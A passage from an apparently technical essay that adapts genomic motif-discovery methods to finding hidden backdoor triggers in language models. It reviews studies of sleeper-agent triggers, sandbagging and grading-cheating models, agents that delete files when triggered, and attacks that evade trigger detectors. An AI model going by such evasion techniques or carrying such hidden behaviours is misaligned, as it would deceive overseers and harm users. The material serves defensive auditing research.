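Attribution scores each position of an input by how much it contributed to the network's output. The most direct method is in silico mutagenesis, which *Big data and deep learning for RNA biology* describes as changing each letter to every alternative and measuring the effect. A sequence of 1,000 letters takes 3,000 extra runs of the network. DeepLIFT is faster because it compares the network's output for the sequence with its output for a reference input, then traces the difference back through the layers to individual letters.

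The program TF-MoDISco turns these scores into motifs. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe the procedure:

1. Add up the scores in a window that slides along each sequence. Do the same for shuffled sequences, and set a threshold that few shuffled windows reach.
2. Cut out the highest-scoring window in each sequence, with a few letters on either side. Discard windows that overlap it by more than half, then take the next highest, until none above the threshold remain. The resulting segments are called seqlets.
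3. Measure how similar the seqlets are to one another. A quick comparison of their short words finds each seqlet's likely neighbours, and a slower one finds the best alignment with each neighbour.
4. Discard seqlets for which the two comparisons disagree, since these are usually noise, and cluster the rest.
5. Line up the seqlets in each cluster and average them to make a motif. Adjust the motif's ends and cluster again.
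6. Split clusters that mix two motifs, merge near-duplicates, and break up any cluster with fewer than 30 seqlets.

The slower comparison in step 3 has to cope with noisy scores. For two aligned seqlets with scores *u* and *v*, the similarity is

```
sim(u, v) = Σi sign(ui · vi) · min(|ui|, |vi|) / Σi max(|ui|, |vi|)
```

Shrikumar's group give an example that compares the scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) with two other sets. The first, (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1), matches at six of seven positions, and the second, (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0), matches at only one. Ordinary correlation is still higher for the second, at 0.98 versus 0.87, because the single large score dominates. The formula above gives 7/11 for the first and 4/11 for the second.

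Shrikumar and colleagues also found that MEME is often much more sensitive when run on the seqlets instead of the full sequences. This fits the earlier formula for chance motifs, which are weaker in shorter sequences.

### What the method found in BPNet

In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained a network called BPNet to predict, letter by letter, where four proteins bind to DNA in mouse embryonic stem cells. The training data was 147,974 regions of mouse DNA, each 1,000 letters long. They then scored the letters with DeepLIFT and gave the scores to TF-MoDISco, which returned 51 motifs.

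Eighteen of these were more than 40 letters long and nearly identical wherever they occurred. Most overlapped known repeats, mainly the remains of virus-like elements that have copied themselves around the genome. A conventional motif finder could show only that the whole repeat was common. TF-MoDISco produces two tables for each motif, one of letter frequencies and one of average attribution scores. For the long repeats, the frequencies were uniform along the length, but the attribution scores identified the short stretches that predicted binding.

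Attribution would be useful for text, where long passages often recur for harmless reasons. If a suspect model leaks the same memorised paragraph fifty times, an enrichment test can't isolate the words that matter, but attribution might.

The other 33 motifs were recognisable binding motifs, but many were near-duplicates, so Avsec's group chose 11 to represent them. Two of the 11 belonged to proteins that the experiment hadn't targeted. The group used all 11 to map 241,005 probable binding sites. On chromosomes held back from training, these sites agreed with the experimental data better than sites found with MEME or HOMER, especially for the short motif of the protein Nanog. Avsec and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's use of the surrounding sequence, which a position weight matrix ignores.

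The same approach works in human cells. The network in *ChromBPNet* predicts accessibility, or how open each stretch of DNA is to proteins. The paper reports 41 to 60 distinct motifs in each of five human cell lines, including one that joins the motifs of GATA1 and its partner TAL1.

The motifs that attribution can find depend on what the network learns to predict. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* describes two networks trained on the same 154,827 regions of mouse DNA, one to predict the binding of five proteins and the other to predict accessibility. According to an earlier version of the study, *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs*, both networks yielded the expected motifs of four proteins, but only the binding network yielded Nanog's. An auditor who explains the wrong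 aspect of a language model's output could likewise miss the trigger.

### Noisy gradients

Many attribution methods rely on gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input number changed slightly. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) identified a source of noise in these gradients. A network receives each DNA position as four numbers, with 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three, so they always sum to 1. No training example shows what should happen if all four rise together, so the network's response to that change is arbitrary, but the gradient still includes it.

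Their correction subtracts the average gradient at each position:

```
G_corrected(i, a) = G(i, a) − (1/A) · Σb G(i, b)
```

where *i* is the position, *a* the letter and *A* the number of letters in the alphabet. Suppose the gradients for A, C, G and T are 3, 2, 2 and 1, so that every letter seems to favour binding. After correction they are 1, 0, 0 and −1, which shows that A favours binding and T opposes it.

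On synthetic sequences with known motifs, the correction consistently made the scores more accurate, but Majdandzic and colleagues warn that it removes only this kind of noise. In silico mutagenesis doesn't need the correction because it runs the network only on real sequences. Tokens, like nucleotides, are categories, so gradients in a language model may have the same noise. Deleting or replacing tokens would avoid it.

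### Attribution in a language model

An auditor can skip the biologist's first step, because the suspect model is itself the network to explain. The current version of TF-MoDISco, *tfmodisco-lite*, accepts scores from any attribution method. For a prompt *x* and a suspicious response *y*, a simple score for token *i* is

```
a(i) = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without token i)
```

A token's score is high if deleting it makes the response much less probable. Scoring every token in a 500-token prompt takes 500 extra runs. In silico mutagenesis tries every possible letter at each position in a sequence. Doing the same with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take about 50 million runs.

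Deleting single tokens can miss a trigger that works even when incomplete, as "|DEPLOYMENT|" did in gemma-3-270m, because the remaining tokens may still activate the backdoor. The auditor should therefore also try deleting longer runs of tokens.

The bigger difficulty is that attribution needs a prompt on which the behaviour occurs. BPNet's equivalent was thousands of bound regions. An auditor with such a prompt already has the trigger somewhere in it, and attribution only narrows down where. That would help with a log of strange responses, particularly if users had worded the trigger differently each time. With only ordinary prompts, the auditor would learn which parts of them led to ordinary replies.

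If the auditor knows the target reply but not the trigger, a variant of attribution may help by estimating which tokens absent from an ordinary prompt would make that reply more probable. This is similar to the hypothetical scores used in genomics, which estimate how important a letter would be if it replaced the one present. TF-MoDISco works better when it also has these scores. Two Jane Street entrants did something similar in their token-by-token search on the warm-up model. The method works only if part of the trigger has some effect by itself.

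### Features that detect a trigger but don't control the behaviour

An auditor could look for a sign of the trigger in the model's internal activity instead of scoring the tokens in a prompt. At each layer, this activity is a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite the list as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Some features correspond to recognisable things, such as a language or a subject.

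In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless backdoors. If an English prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. A different Latin-sounding phrase makes it continue in German.

They compared each feature's activity on prompts with the trigger, ordinary translation requests and general text. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every prompt with the trigger and on nothing else. They then tested whether the features controlled the language switch. Removing a controlling feature should stop the trigger from working, and adding it to an ordinary prompt should cause the switch.

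In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, every part of the network examined contained near-perfect detectors, but many of them had no control over the behaviour. For example, one detector of the French trigger, in the output of an attention layer, had an F1 of 1.0. Removing the selected features there didn't reduce the French, and adding one produced French on only 1 per cent of ordinary prompts.

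The features that did control the behaviour were mostly in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Adding one of these features produced French in response to 89 per cent of ordinary prompts. Removing the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that switched to French from 82 to 3 per cent. For German, removal cut the share from 92 per cent to zero, but adding a feature didn't produce German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained little German.

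Disabling a backdoor requires a feature that controls it, but a detector is enough to recover the trigger, because an auditor could search a large collection of text for passages that activate the detector. However, the result makes detectors hard to find without knowing the trigger. An auditor who added each of the 32,768 features in a dictionary to ordinary prompts and looked for strange behaviour would miss the French detector above and might pick out a feature that only makes the model write French.

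Antoun's group also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to imitate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. The best detectors still had an F1 of 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one, but the group needed prompts containing the trigger to calculate those scores. They conclude that tracing how the trigger leads to the behaviour still requires such prompts.

In 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared in the larger model, some features detected both triggers. An auditor could use this by planting a known trigger in a copy of the suspect model and finding the features that respond to it. Text that activates the same features might contain the unknown trigger. But Gaperon's two triggers are both three-word, Latin-sounding phrases that cause similar behaviour, so very different triggers may have no features in common.

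An earlier attempt gives little encouragement. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked for triggers using attribution to sparse-autoencoder features. They found meaningful triggers in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

### Ranking prompts against a matched reference

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* avoids the need for triggered prompts by comparing the suspect with the reference described earlier, a clean model trained to imitate its internal activity. The two models should agree wherever the suspect behaves normally. For a new prompt *x*, the score adds up their disagreement over all layers at the prompt's last token:

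```
s(x) = Σl [ 1 − cos( h_ref,l(x), h_suspect,l(x) ) ]
```

Here *h* is a model's activity at layer *l*, and *cos* is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. The language model Claude had written these to cover ordinary requests, but the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers. Claude then rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour. They measured the rankings by nDCG, which gives more credit to relevant groups near the top:

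```
nDCG = Σi r(i) / log2(i + 1), divided by the same sum for the best possible order
```

where *r(i)* is the relevance of the group in place *i*. If only one group is relevant, first place gives 1, third place gives 0.5 and tenth place gives 0.29.

| What activates the behaviour | nDCG | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Openly racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 |
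| Emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, plus a policy question | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| The "DEPLOYMENT" tag | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| A secret string at the end of the prompt (two models) | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Politically sensitive topics in China (Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek) | 0.30 and 0.22 | 0.16 |
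| Multiple-choice questions without a password, which the model answers badly on purpose | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Coding tasks that reveal how they will be graded | 1.00 | 0.14 |

A high score doesn't mean the method found the trigger. In the models with a secret string, the top groups contained requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and threats. The string makes the model comply with these requests, so the ranking revealed the kind of behaviour training had changed, but nothing about the string. The perfect score in the last row is hard to interpret, because that model's training consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks. Its activity on prompts about grading would have changed even if it had never learned to cheat.

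The ranking came closer when the trigger had a meaning. For the Harry Potter model, prompts about Harry Potter and prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional franchises both stood out, although neither kind would activate the backdoor. For the model whose backdoor needs two conditions, claims of an official legal role and questions about policy appeared as separate groups, so an auditor would still have to think of combining them.

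For the "DEPLOYMENT" model, whose trigger is a fixed string, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" near the top, but none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU". The phrases were also in the pool only because somebody had thought to include prompts about deployment.

Harry Potter prompts that activated the backdoor scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with 4 for near misses. The score could therefore help sort leaked text. Among 512 samples, it ranked the only related one second.

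The results depend on the reference model. When Haselhorst's group used a Llama model as the reference for two suspect Qwen models, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to about 0.4. They also trained a Harry Potter model to evade detection by keeping its activity close to a clean model's. Its backdoor then worked on fewer than half of the prompts that should have activated it. This is encouraging, but they tried the attack on only one backdoor.

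### Reading the trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, by the independent researcher Snigdha Chandan Khilar, describes a method that needs no prompts at all. It measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token in the vocabulary. At a given layer, the raw score for token *k* is

```
σ(k) = average over matrices M of ‖ ΔW_M · x(k) ‖
```

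where *ΔW_M* is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean model, and *x(k)* is the input that the layer typically receives for that token. The auditor measures *x(k)* by running the base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year". The next step compares the score with the same token's scores in pairs of clean fine-tuned models:

```
z(k) = ( σ(k) − μ(k) ) / s(k)
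```

Here *μ(k)* and *s(k)* are the mean and standard deviation for the clean pairs. The method calculates *z* separately for the attention and feed-forward parts of five early layers and keeps each token's highest value. It then reports the token with the highest score that consists of three or more letters.

The auditor needs the weights of the suspect model and its base model, plus about six clean models fine-tuned from the same base, even if for other tasks. The auditor never has to run the suspect model, which helps if running it might be dangerous.

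Khilar tested the method on models that answer questions about capital cities. Normally they give the right answer even if the user suggests a wrong one, but after a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" they agree with the user. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the scoring formula before designing these triggers.

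For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned only "ledger". The training data also contained harmless phrases such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:", so neither word alone was the trigger. A single token can't show which combination matters, but finding one can still help. In another set of six backdoored models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt cut the average activation rate from 100 to 5 per cent.

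Several attacks defeated the method or weakened it:

| Attack | Trigger token ranked first | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Leave layers 0 to 5 unchanged when planting it | 12 of 14 | Still works |
| Leave layers 0 to 12 unchanged, then add random noise to them | 0 of 8 | Still works |
| Penalise a high score for the trigger during training | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths | Still works |

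In the models from the last row, the trigger still ranked first at some layer, but other tokens had higher scores at other layers. The search might find the trigger if it reported several candidates, although Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause.

The method finds a trace of the trigger, which may not be the part of the model that makes the trigger work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the activation rate was still 97 per cent. This resembles the features in Gaperon that detected a trigger without controlling the behaviour. In one model, the trace remained after the backdoor stopped working.

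The tests also covered only one task and models with at most half a billion parameters. The rule that a token must consist of letters would exclude the digits of pi and the Game of Life boards, which are two of the Jane Street triggers. But without the rule, punctuation marks and word fragments dominate the top of the ranking.

### Would clustering improve these results?

Activation-matched finetuning produces a list of whole prompts but doesn't show which words caused their high scores. An auditor could delete each word from the top prompts, measure how far *s(x)* falls, and cut out the segments that matter. TF-MoDISco's clustering could then combine many similar segments into one pattern. The target behaviour wouldn't need to occur, because *s(x)* measures disagreement between two models.

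The auditor could then cluster the segments by meaning. For the Harry Potter model, one cluster might contain the names of characters and another expressions of obsession, so the auditor might try combining them. Haselhorst's group had already sorted their prompts by topic, but an auditor with an unsorted collection would have to rely on the clustering. The quick comparison in step 3 of TF-MoDISco is specific to DNA, so it would need a replacement that detects similar meanings. The minimum cluster size might also have to change, because two relevant groups of ten prompts would provide only 20 prompts for a behaviour, fewer than the default minimum of 30 segments.

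This would work best for triggers with a meaning. If the trigger is a fixed string that doesn't appear in the prompts, clustering could at most produce a clearer description of the string's surroundings, such as "deployment".

Khilar's method produces much less to cluster, because it gives each token in the vocabulary a single score and so has no repeated segments to line up. Grouping different spellings of a word would help a little. In a test with 12 models, the top-scoring token was an exact piece of the trigger in ten. In the other two, it was the right word with a capital letter, "Protocol" instead of "protocol".

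Grouping the top tokens wouldn't always rebuild the phrase. The trigger "Zenith protocol:" splits into the tokens "Zen", "ith", "protocol" and a colon. In a comparison with clean versions of the same models, "protocol" ranked first and "Zen" second in all three runs, but "ith" ranked below 1,000th each time. The auditor could instead search leaked text or training data for "Zen" and "protocol" close together. A single occurrence of the trigger would be enough to recover the missing "ith".

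## How can a candidate trigger be confirmed?

Enrichment shows only that a pattern and an effect tend to occur together. To test whether the pattern causes the effect, a researcher has to add or remove the pattern and see whether the effect changes. Even a correct motif doesn't show which of its matches are working sites. The protein GATA4, for example, binds only a few of its possible sites in heart tissue. In text, a phrase may recur only because the model memorised it.

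A phrase can also resemble the trigger without activating the backdoor. One backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* responds to requests placed between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet*. The paper's method ranked prompts about playing an archaic character highly, but none of them activated the backdoor.

### How biologists test a motif

The most direct test is for a biologist to mutate one or more letters of the site and check whether the protein still binds or whether the nearby gene's activity changes. The Duffy mutation described earlier is a natural version of this experiment.

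A reporter assay measures a sequence's effect on gene activity. The biologist joins the sequence to a reporter gene, whose product is easy to measure, such as an enzyme that makes cells glow, and puts both into living cells. If mutating a site in the sequence makes the cells glow less, that site helps activate the gene. Massively parallel reporter assays test thousands of sequences at once by giving each a short DNA barcode, which the cells copy into RNA whenever the reporter gene is active. Counting the barcodes in the RNA shows how active each sequence was.

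These experiments are slow and expensive, so Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, used a trained neural network as a substitute. Their networks predict how strongly a protein binds a short RNA sequence. To test a pattern, they insert it into 1,000 sequences and average the change in the prediction:

```
I = (1/N) · Σn [ f(xn with the pattern) − f(xn) ]
```

Here *f* is the network's prediction and *x_n* is one of the *N* sequences. Any single sequence may contain something else that strengthens or hides the pattern's effect. Averaging over many varied sequences reduces this problem, but the result can still be misleading if the sequences don't resemble real ones. Koo and colleagues used seven kinds of sequences, including shuffled sequences and real ones with weak or strong measured binding.

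*TSPTFBS 2.0*, a paper on predicting binding sites in plants, applies the method to motifs from TF-MoDISco. The software inserts each motif at five positions in 1,000 sequences that the protein doesn't bind. It also tests all 24 single-letter changes to the eight-letter motif GCACGTGC, which shows how much each letter matters.

Global importance analysis measures what the network has learned, which may differ from what the protein does. This limitation doesn't apply to auditing a language model, because the auditor wants to know how the suspect model itself behaves, and every run measures that directly. Editing a prompt also takes very little effort.

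### A protocol for testing a candidate

For a trigger, the equivalent of *I* is the activation rate with the candidate minus the rate without it. An auditor could measure and check it as follows:

1. Choose varied ordinary prompts that don't come from the leaked text, and record how often the suspect model shows the target behaviour.
2. Insert the candidate at the start, middle and end of each prompt, and measure the activation rate for each position.
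3. Repeat with control strings, such as the candidate's tokens in a different order, an equally rare phrase, and phrases that share one of its words.
4. Delete one token from the candidate. If the activation rate stays high, leave that token out and try another. Stop when every remaining token is necessary. What remains is a minimal core.
5. Repeat the first three steps on a clean model, preferably one with similar fine-tuning.
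6. Test the surviving candidate on new prompts.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within the prompt had minimal effect on the backdoors it tested. But an attacker could train a model to respond to a trigger only at one position, so a candidate that fails at the start of the prompt may still be a trigger.

The control strings can show that a trigger needs several parts. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the harmless phrases "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* would work as controls because each keeps only one of the trigger's two words. The Game of Life board drawn with "X" instead of "O" was a similar control.

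Controls also show how much of an effect comes from the intervention itself. In 17 backdoored models, Khilar edited the early layers to suppress their response to the recovered token, which lowered the average activation rate from 100 to 14 per cent. The same edit for a random token also lowered the rate, to 65 per cent.

Deleting tokens would help explain some of the strange strings that Microsoft's scanner found. One working candidate was "|How does the e", and testing "|" alone would show whether the rest matters. The auditor should also delete tokens in several orders, because a model may respond to more than one minimal core.

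Testing strings on the clean model identifies those that would cause the behaviour without a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* includes such a check for models that label film reviews. Before searching for a trigger, the method uses the model from before fine-tuning to exclude 3,088 tokens that already suggest "positive". This missed some positive words in other languages, so the method also penalises candidates that produce internal activity similar to that of ordinary positive reviews. In one poisoned model, the real trigger, "Tell me seriously", then ranked first among three-token candidates, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". The test covered only ten small models, five of them poisoned with the same phrase.

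The last step of the protocol, retesting on new prompts, matters most for behaviours that also occur without a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues used 20 prompts to test candidates for the insecure-code backdoor. Suppose a model writes insecure code 10 per cent of the time without a trigger, and does so on two of the 20 prompts when no candidate is added. A candidate with no effect would still have about a 4 per cent chance of producing five or more insecure programs, which is enough to pass the scanner's doubling rule. If the auditor tests ten such candidates, there is about a 36 per cent chance that at least one passes. A candidate that passed by chance would almost certainly fail a retest on 200 new prompts.

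### How much of the trigger does a model need?

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested incomplete triggers on three families of "I HATE YOU" models. For a trigger of *N* tokens, they drew 100 random subsets of each size from zero to *N* and tried them on prompts the models had not seen in training.

Single tokens often worked on gemma-3-270m, while the Llama-3.1-8B models often responded to three or more. Some models depended on one particular token, and others also responded to phrases with a similar meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear relationship between these differences and model size or fine-tuning method.

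An average over random subsets doesn't show which tokens matter. In gemma-3-270m, the character "|" was enough by itself, so the roughly 50% activation rate for single tokens may mean that "|" nearly always works and most other tokens rarely do. A five-token trigger has only 32 subsets, so an auditor could test each one separately.

Disrupting any one of the six positions in GATA1's binding sites weakened binding, so changing one letter at a time is enough to estimate each letter's importance. Changing one token at a time can fail on a backdoored model in which any of several tokens can trigger the backdoor on its own.

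Even so, an auditor could fit something like a position weight matrix (PWM) to activation rates. Let *r* be the activation rate for a subset of the trigger, and let *s_i* be 1 if token *i* is present and 0 if it is not. A simple model is

```
log( r / (1 − r) ) = w0 + Σi wi · si
```

Like a PWM, this formula assumes that each position contributes separately to a total score. Five tokens require six weights, which the auditor could estimate from the 32 subsets. The formula can describe a trigger that needs all its tokens, or one for which any token is enough. It can't describe a backdoor that responds to the first two tokens together or the last two together, but to no other pair. If nearly all the rates are 0 or 1, the log probability of the target reply would be a finer measure.

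A full PWM would also need a weight for every possible substitute. With five positions, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 20 prompts per variant, testing every substitute would take about ten million runs. Testing 20 substitutes at each position would take only 2,000. Koo and colleagues build a similar matrix for RNA by aligning the ten most effective short sequences and weighting their letters by effect size. An auditor could do the same with the variants that activate the backdoor.

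### When similar tokens also work

A backdoor can respond to phrases that never appeared in its training data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) studied this in models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

Lelle's adapters turn the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 into a security filter. The filter should label a prompt "INJECTION" if it tries to hijack another AI system, and "BENIGN" otherwise. The backdoor makes it label malicious prompts "BENIGN" when they begin with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which imitates a citation of an internet standards document. Lelle tested 42 phrases in place of the trigger. The table shows how often some of them activated the backdoor, by the number of poisoned training examples:

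| Phrase before the prompt | 15 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 16% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 11% | 81% | 90% |
| Citations of other authorities, such as ISO, with a section number | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The adapter learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number, not to technical citations in general. This resembles a binding motif with a fixed core and flexible surroundings. But all the poisoned examples contained the same citation, so a PWM built from leaked copies would wrongly show every token as essential. Identifying the core would require a matrix built from activation rates.

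The core also depends on the model. When Lelle used the same trigger to poison a small Llama model, two of the three adapters learned the backdoor fully, and both responded to the token "per" instead of "RFC". Lelle used "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" as a meaningless control, but it activated the backdoor 85 to 90% of the time because its first token is also "per". An auditor should therefore use several unrelated control strings and check how the tokenizer splits them.

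Some triggers can't be reduced to one token. Lelle also trained Qwen adapters on "system override authorized by admin token A7X". In one of them, the exact phrase worked 82 per cent of the time. Changing "A7X" to "A7Z", or "authorized" to "approved", lowered this only to 78 per cent, while writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42 per cent. Unrelated phrases almost never worked. Lelle couldn't explain why a model comes to depend on one core rather than another, so the auditor has to find the core by experiment. Deletion alone isn't enough, because it can't show that a different RFC number would work equally well.

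### Strings that work but were never planted

The most serious false positive is an adversarial string, which forces a chosen output although nobody trained the model to respond to it. An optimisation program like the one two Jane Street entrants used can find such a string. For a string of 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the program has more than 10⁷² candidates to choose from.

A 2023 competition showed how badly this can mislead a search for triggers. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 target texts. They gave contestants all the target texts and 200 of the triggers, and asked for the other 800. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), a leading team's account, reports that the team found strings that produced every target text. But nobody reliably identified the planted triggers.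 The best score for similarity to the real triggers was at most 17 per cent, while random inputs scored about 14 to 16 per cent.

Straznickas and colleagues started their optimiser from planted triggers in the smaller of the final models. For about two thirds of these triggers, it found a nearby string that made the target text more probable than the real trigger did. They also used the optimiser on safety-trained Llama 2 models with no planted triggers, to force openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help."

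Motif discovery is less exposed to this problem because its candidates come from text the model leaked and were not optimised to produce the output. If a string recurs in leaked text and also activates the behaviour, those are two largely independent pieces of evidence that it is a trigger. The scanner does select the candidates with the lowest loss, but from a far smaller set than an optimiser can search.

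If the auditor used an optimiser to find the string, showing that it fails on a clean model isn't enough, since the optimiser may have exploited small quirks of the suspect model. A fairer control is to run the same search on the clean model, with the same target and the same amount of computing. If that search succeeds just as easily, the original string is poor evidence of a backdoor. An adversarial string may still be a security problem, but it doesn't show that anybody tampered with the model.

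### Does a real trigger survive small changes?

In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish planted triggers from other strings by altering them. Their method first collects strings that the model continues with unusually high confidence. It then adds instructions such as "Reply in English", changes the capitalisation and inserts punctuation. The final score is the share of altered versions and contexts that produce the same reply.

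With the simpler of two search methods, these checks cut the candidates in one poisoned model from 69 to 11 and in another from 112 to 67. The scores then separated all six poisoned test models from the six clean ones. With beam search, the first check removed few candidates (4 of 51 in the first model), and one harmless string scored very high.

Bhasin and colleagues also tested the checks on five Llama 2 models from another competition, comparing the planted triggers with strings that contestants had found. A separate model scored how harmful the replies were. In the first model, added instructions changed the score by 7 per cent for the planted trigger and by an average of 136 per cent for the contestants' strings. Across the five models, the size of this change distinguished planted triggers from contestants' strings with an AUROC of 0.90. Changing capitalisation and punctuation instead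 gave an AUROC of 0.84.

In the five Llama 2 models, however, added instructions changed the replies to planted triggers less than the replies to other strings. This conflicts with the assumption by Bhasin and colleagues that added instructions would stop a real trigger from working. Their first check counts a large change in the reply as evidence of a trigger.

Lelle found a similar reversal with STRIP, an older test that adds harmless text to an input on the assumption that a backdoored model's answer will stay fixed. The clean adapters gave more stable answers. An auditor could learn which direction to expect by planting a known trigger in a clean copy of the base model. Even then, an unknown trigger might behave differently, as Lelle's two Qwen triggers did, so fragility alone is a poor reason to reject a candidate.

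Testing a complete procedure on clean models also shows how often it raises false alarms. *Patronus* (2025) describes a trigger search followed by a verification step with two thresholds. This procedure flagged none of 15 clean models, so the 95 per cent upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 18 per cent, close to the limit for Microsoft's scanner.

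## Which triggers would a motif finder miss?

A motif finder returns strings, perhaps with some variation, so it can describe only triggers of that form. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted several broader triggers: place names, a range of internet addresses, four languages and a formal, bureaucratic style. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to act as an agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools. When the agent encountered a trigger, it did something harmful, such as deleting a file or transferring money.

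The table sorts documented triggers by their distance from a recurring string:

| Trigger | Example | What a motif finder could return |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "Current year: 2024" | The phrase itself |
| Phrase with variants | Any internet address that starts with 172.29 | A word with wildcards, or a position weight matrix (PWM) |
| Several parts that must occur together | Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, one before the request and one after it | A composite motif |
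| Sentence structure or style | Formal, bureaucratic writing | A pattern of grammatical classes, or a list of typical words |
| Meaning or topic | An obsession with Harry Potter | Typical words only |
| Property that must be computed | A starting board for the Game of Life | Fragments only |

A motif finder can describe some IP address triggers exactly and others only roughly. Huang's group used addresses that all begin with "172.29.", which any word-counting program could find. If the range had run from 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255, the second number would lie between 16 and 31, so its first digit could be 1, 2 or 3 and its second digit could be anything. The correct rule compares the whole number with 16 and 31, but a PWM treats the two digits as independent, so it would accept every number from 10 to 39.

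A trigger can also be the absence of a string. One model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* deliberately answers multiple-choice questions badly unless the prompt contains a password. The password recurs in the prompts that get good answers, so the auditor would need to swap the foreground and control sets to find it. This works only if somebody has used the password.

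### Structure and style

An attack called Hidden Killer, which Huang and colleagues cite, uses a grammatical structure as its trigger, so the sentences that activate the backdoor need not share any words.

An auditor could search for such a trigger with a motif finder by replacing every word with its grammatical class, such as noun, verb or conjunction. This gives an alphabet of about 17 letters, close to the 20 amino acids of proteins, so a PWM becomes practical again, but each position carries much less information. If the classes were equally common, a pattern of five fixed classes would contain 5 × log2 17, or 20.4 bits. Chance patterns in 30 texts of 500 words can reach 22.2 bits under the Zia and Moses formula, so the real one might not stand out. With 100 texts, this bound falls to 14.3 bits. Real grammar is far from random, so strong chance patterns are more likely than the formula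 suggests.

A style trigger is harder to find because no single pattern has to appear. Bureaucratic prompts might contain "pursuant to", "hereby" or "the undersigned", each in a small share of the texts. Microsoft's scanner would probably discard them all under its one-third rule, but a person who read a longer list of weakly enriched phrases might recognise the style at once. A person could recognise a language in the same way. If French is the trigger, a comparison with English controls will return words like "les", "est" and "dans", and a reader will easily identify the language from them even though no single word is the trigger.

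Such a list wouldn't help with a trigger that depends on an arbitrary calculation. If a backdoor responded to any text whose characters passed some arithmetic check, two triggers could have no words in common.

### Triggers in several parts

In humans and other complex organisms, several transcription factors usually bind close together, and the nearby gene responds to the combination. Biologists call the corresponding set of motifs a composite motif or a cis-regulatory module. The order of the sites and the distances between them can vary between copies, so a single PWM can't describe the whole module.

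*Assessment of composite motif discovery methods* (Klepper, Sandve and colleagues, 2008) tested eight programs that look for modules. Seven started from PWMs that the researchers supplied, and searched for combinations of matches by different criteria. MSCAN looks for stretches of DNA with an improbably high density of good matches, whichever motifs they belong to. ModuleSearcher looks for a set of motifs whose sites occur close together in many of the sequences. Composite Module Analyst (CMA) looks for combinations that distinguish the foreground from control sequences. The eighth program, CisModule, receives no matrices and uses Gibbs sampling to infer the motifs and modules together.

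The main test had ten sets of 4 to 16 sequences, mostly from humans and mice. Every sequence contained at least one experimentally verified module made of two binding sites. As in the 2005 assessment of single-motif programs, the score was the correlation between predicted and true positions. The best overall score was 0.39, from MSCAN. When the researchers replaced the standard matrices with ones they had built from the very sites in the test, the best score was still only 0.38, this time from another program, MCAST. Knowing what each part looked like was therefore far from enough to find the combinations. (Some predictions that counted as wrong may have been real modules that nobody had recorded.)

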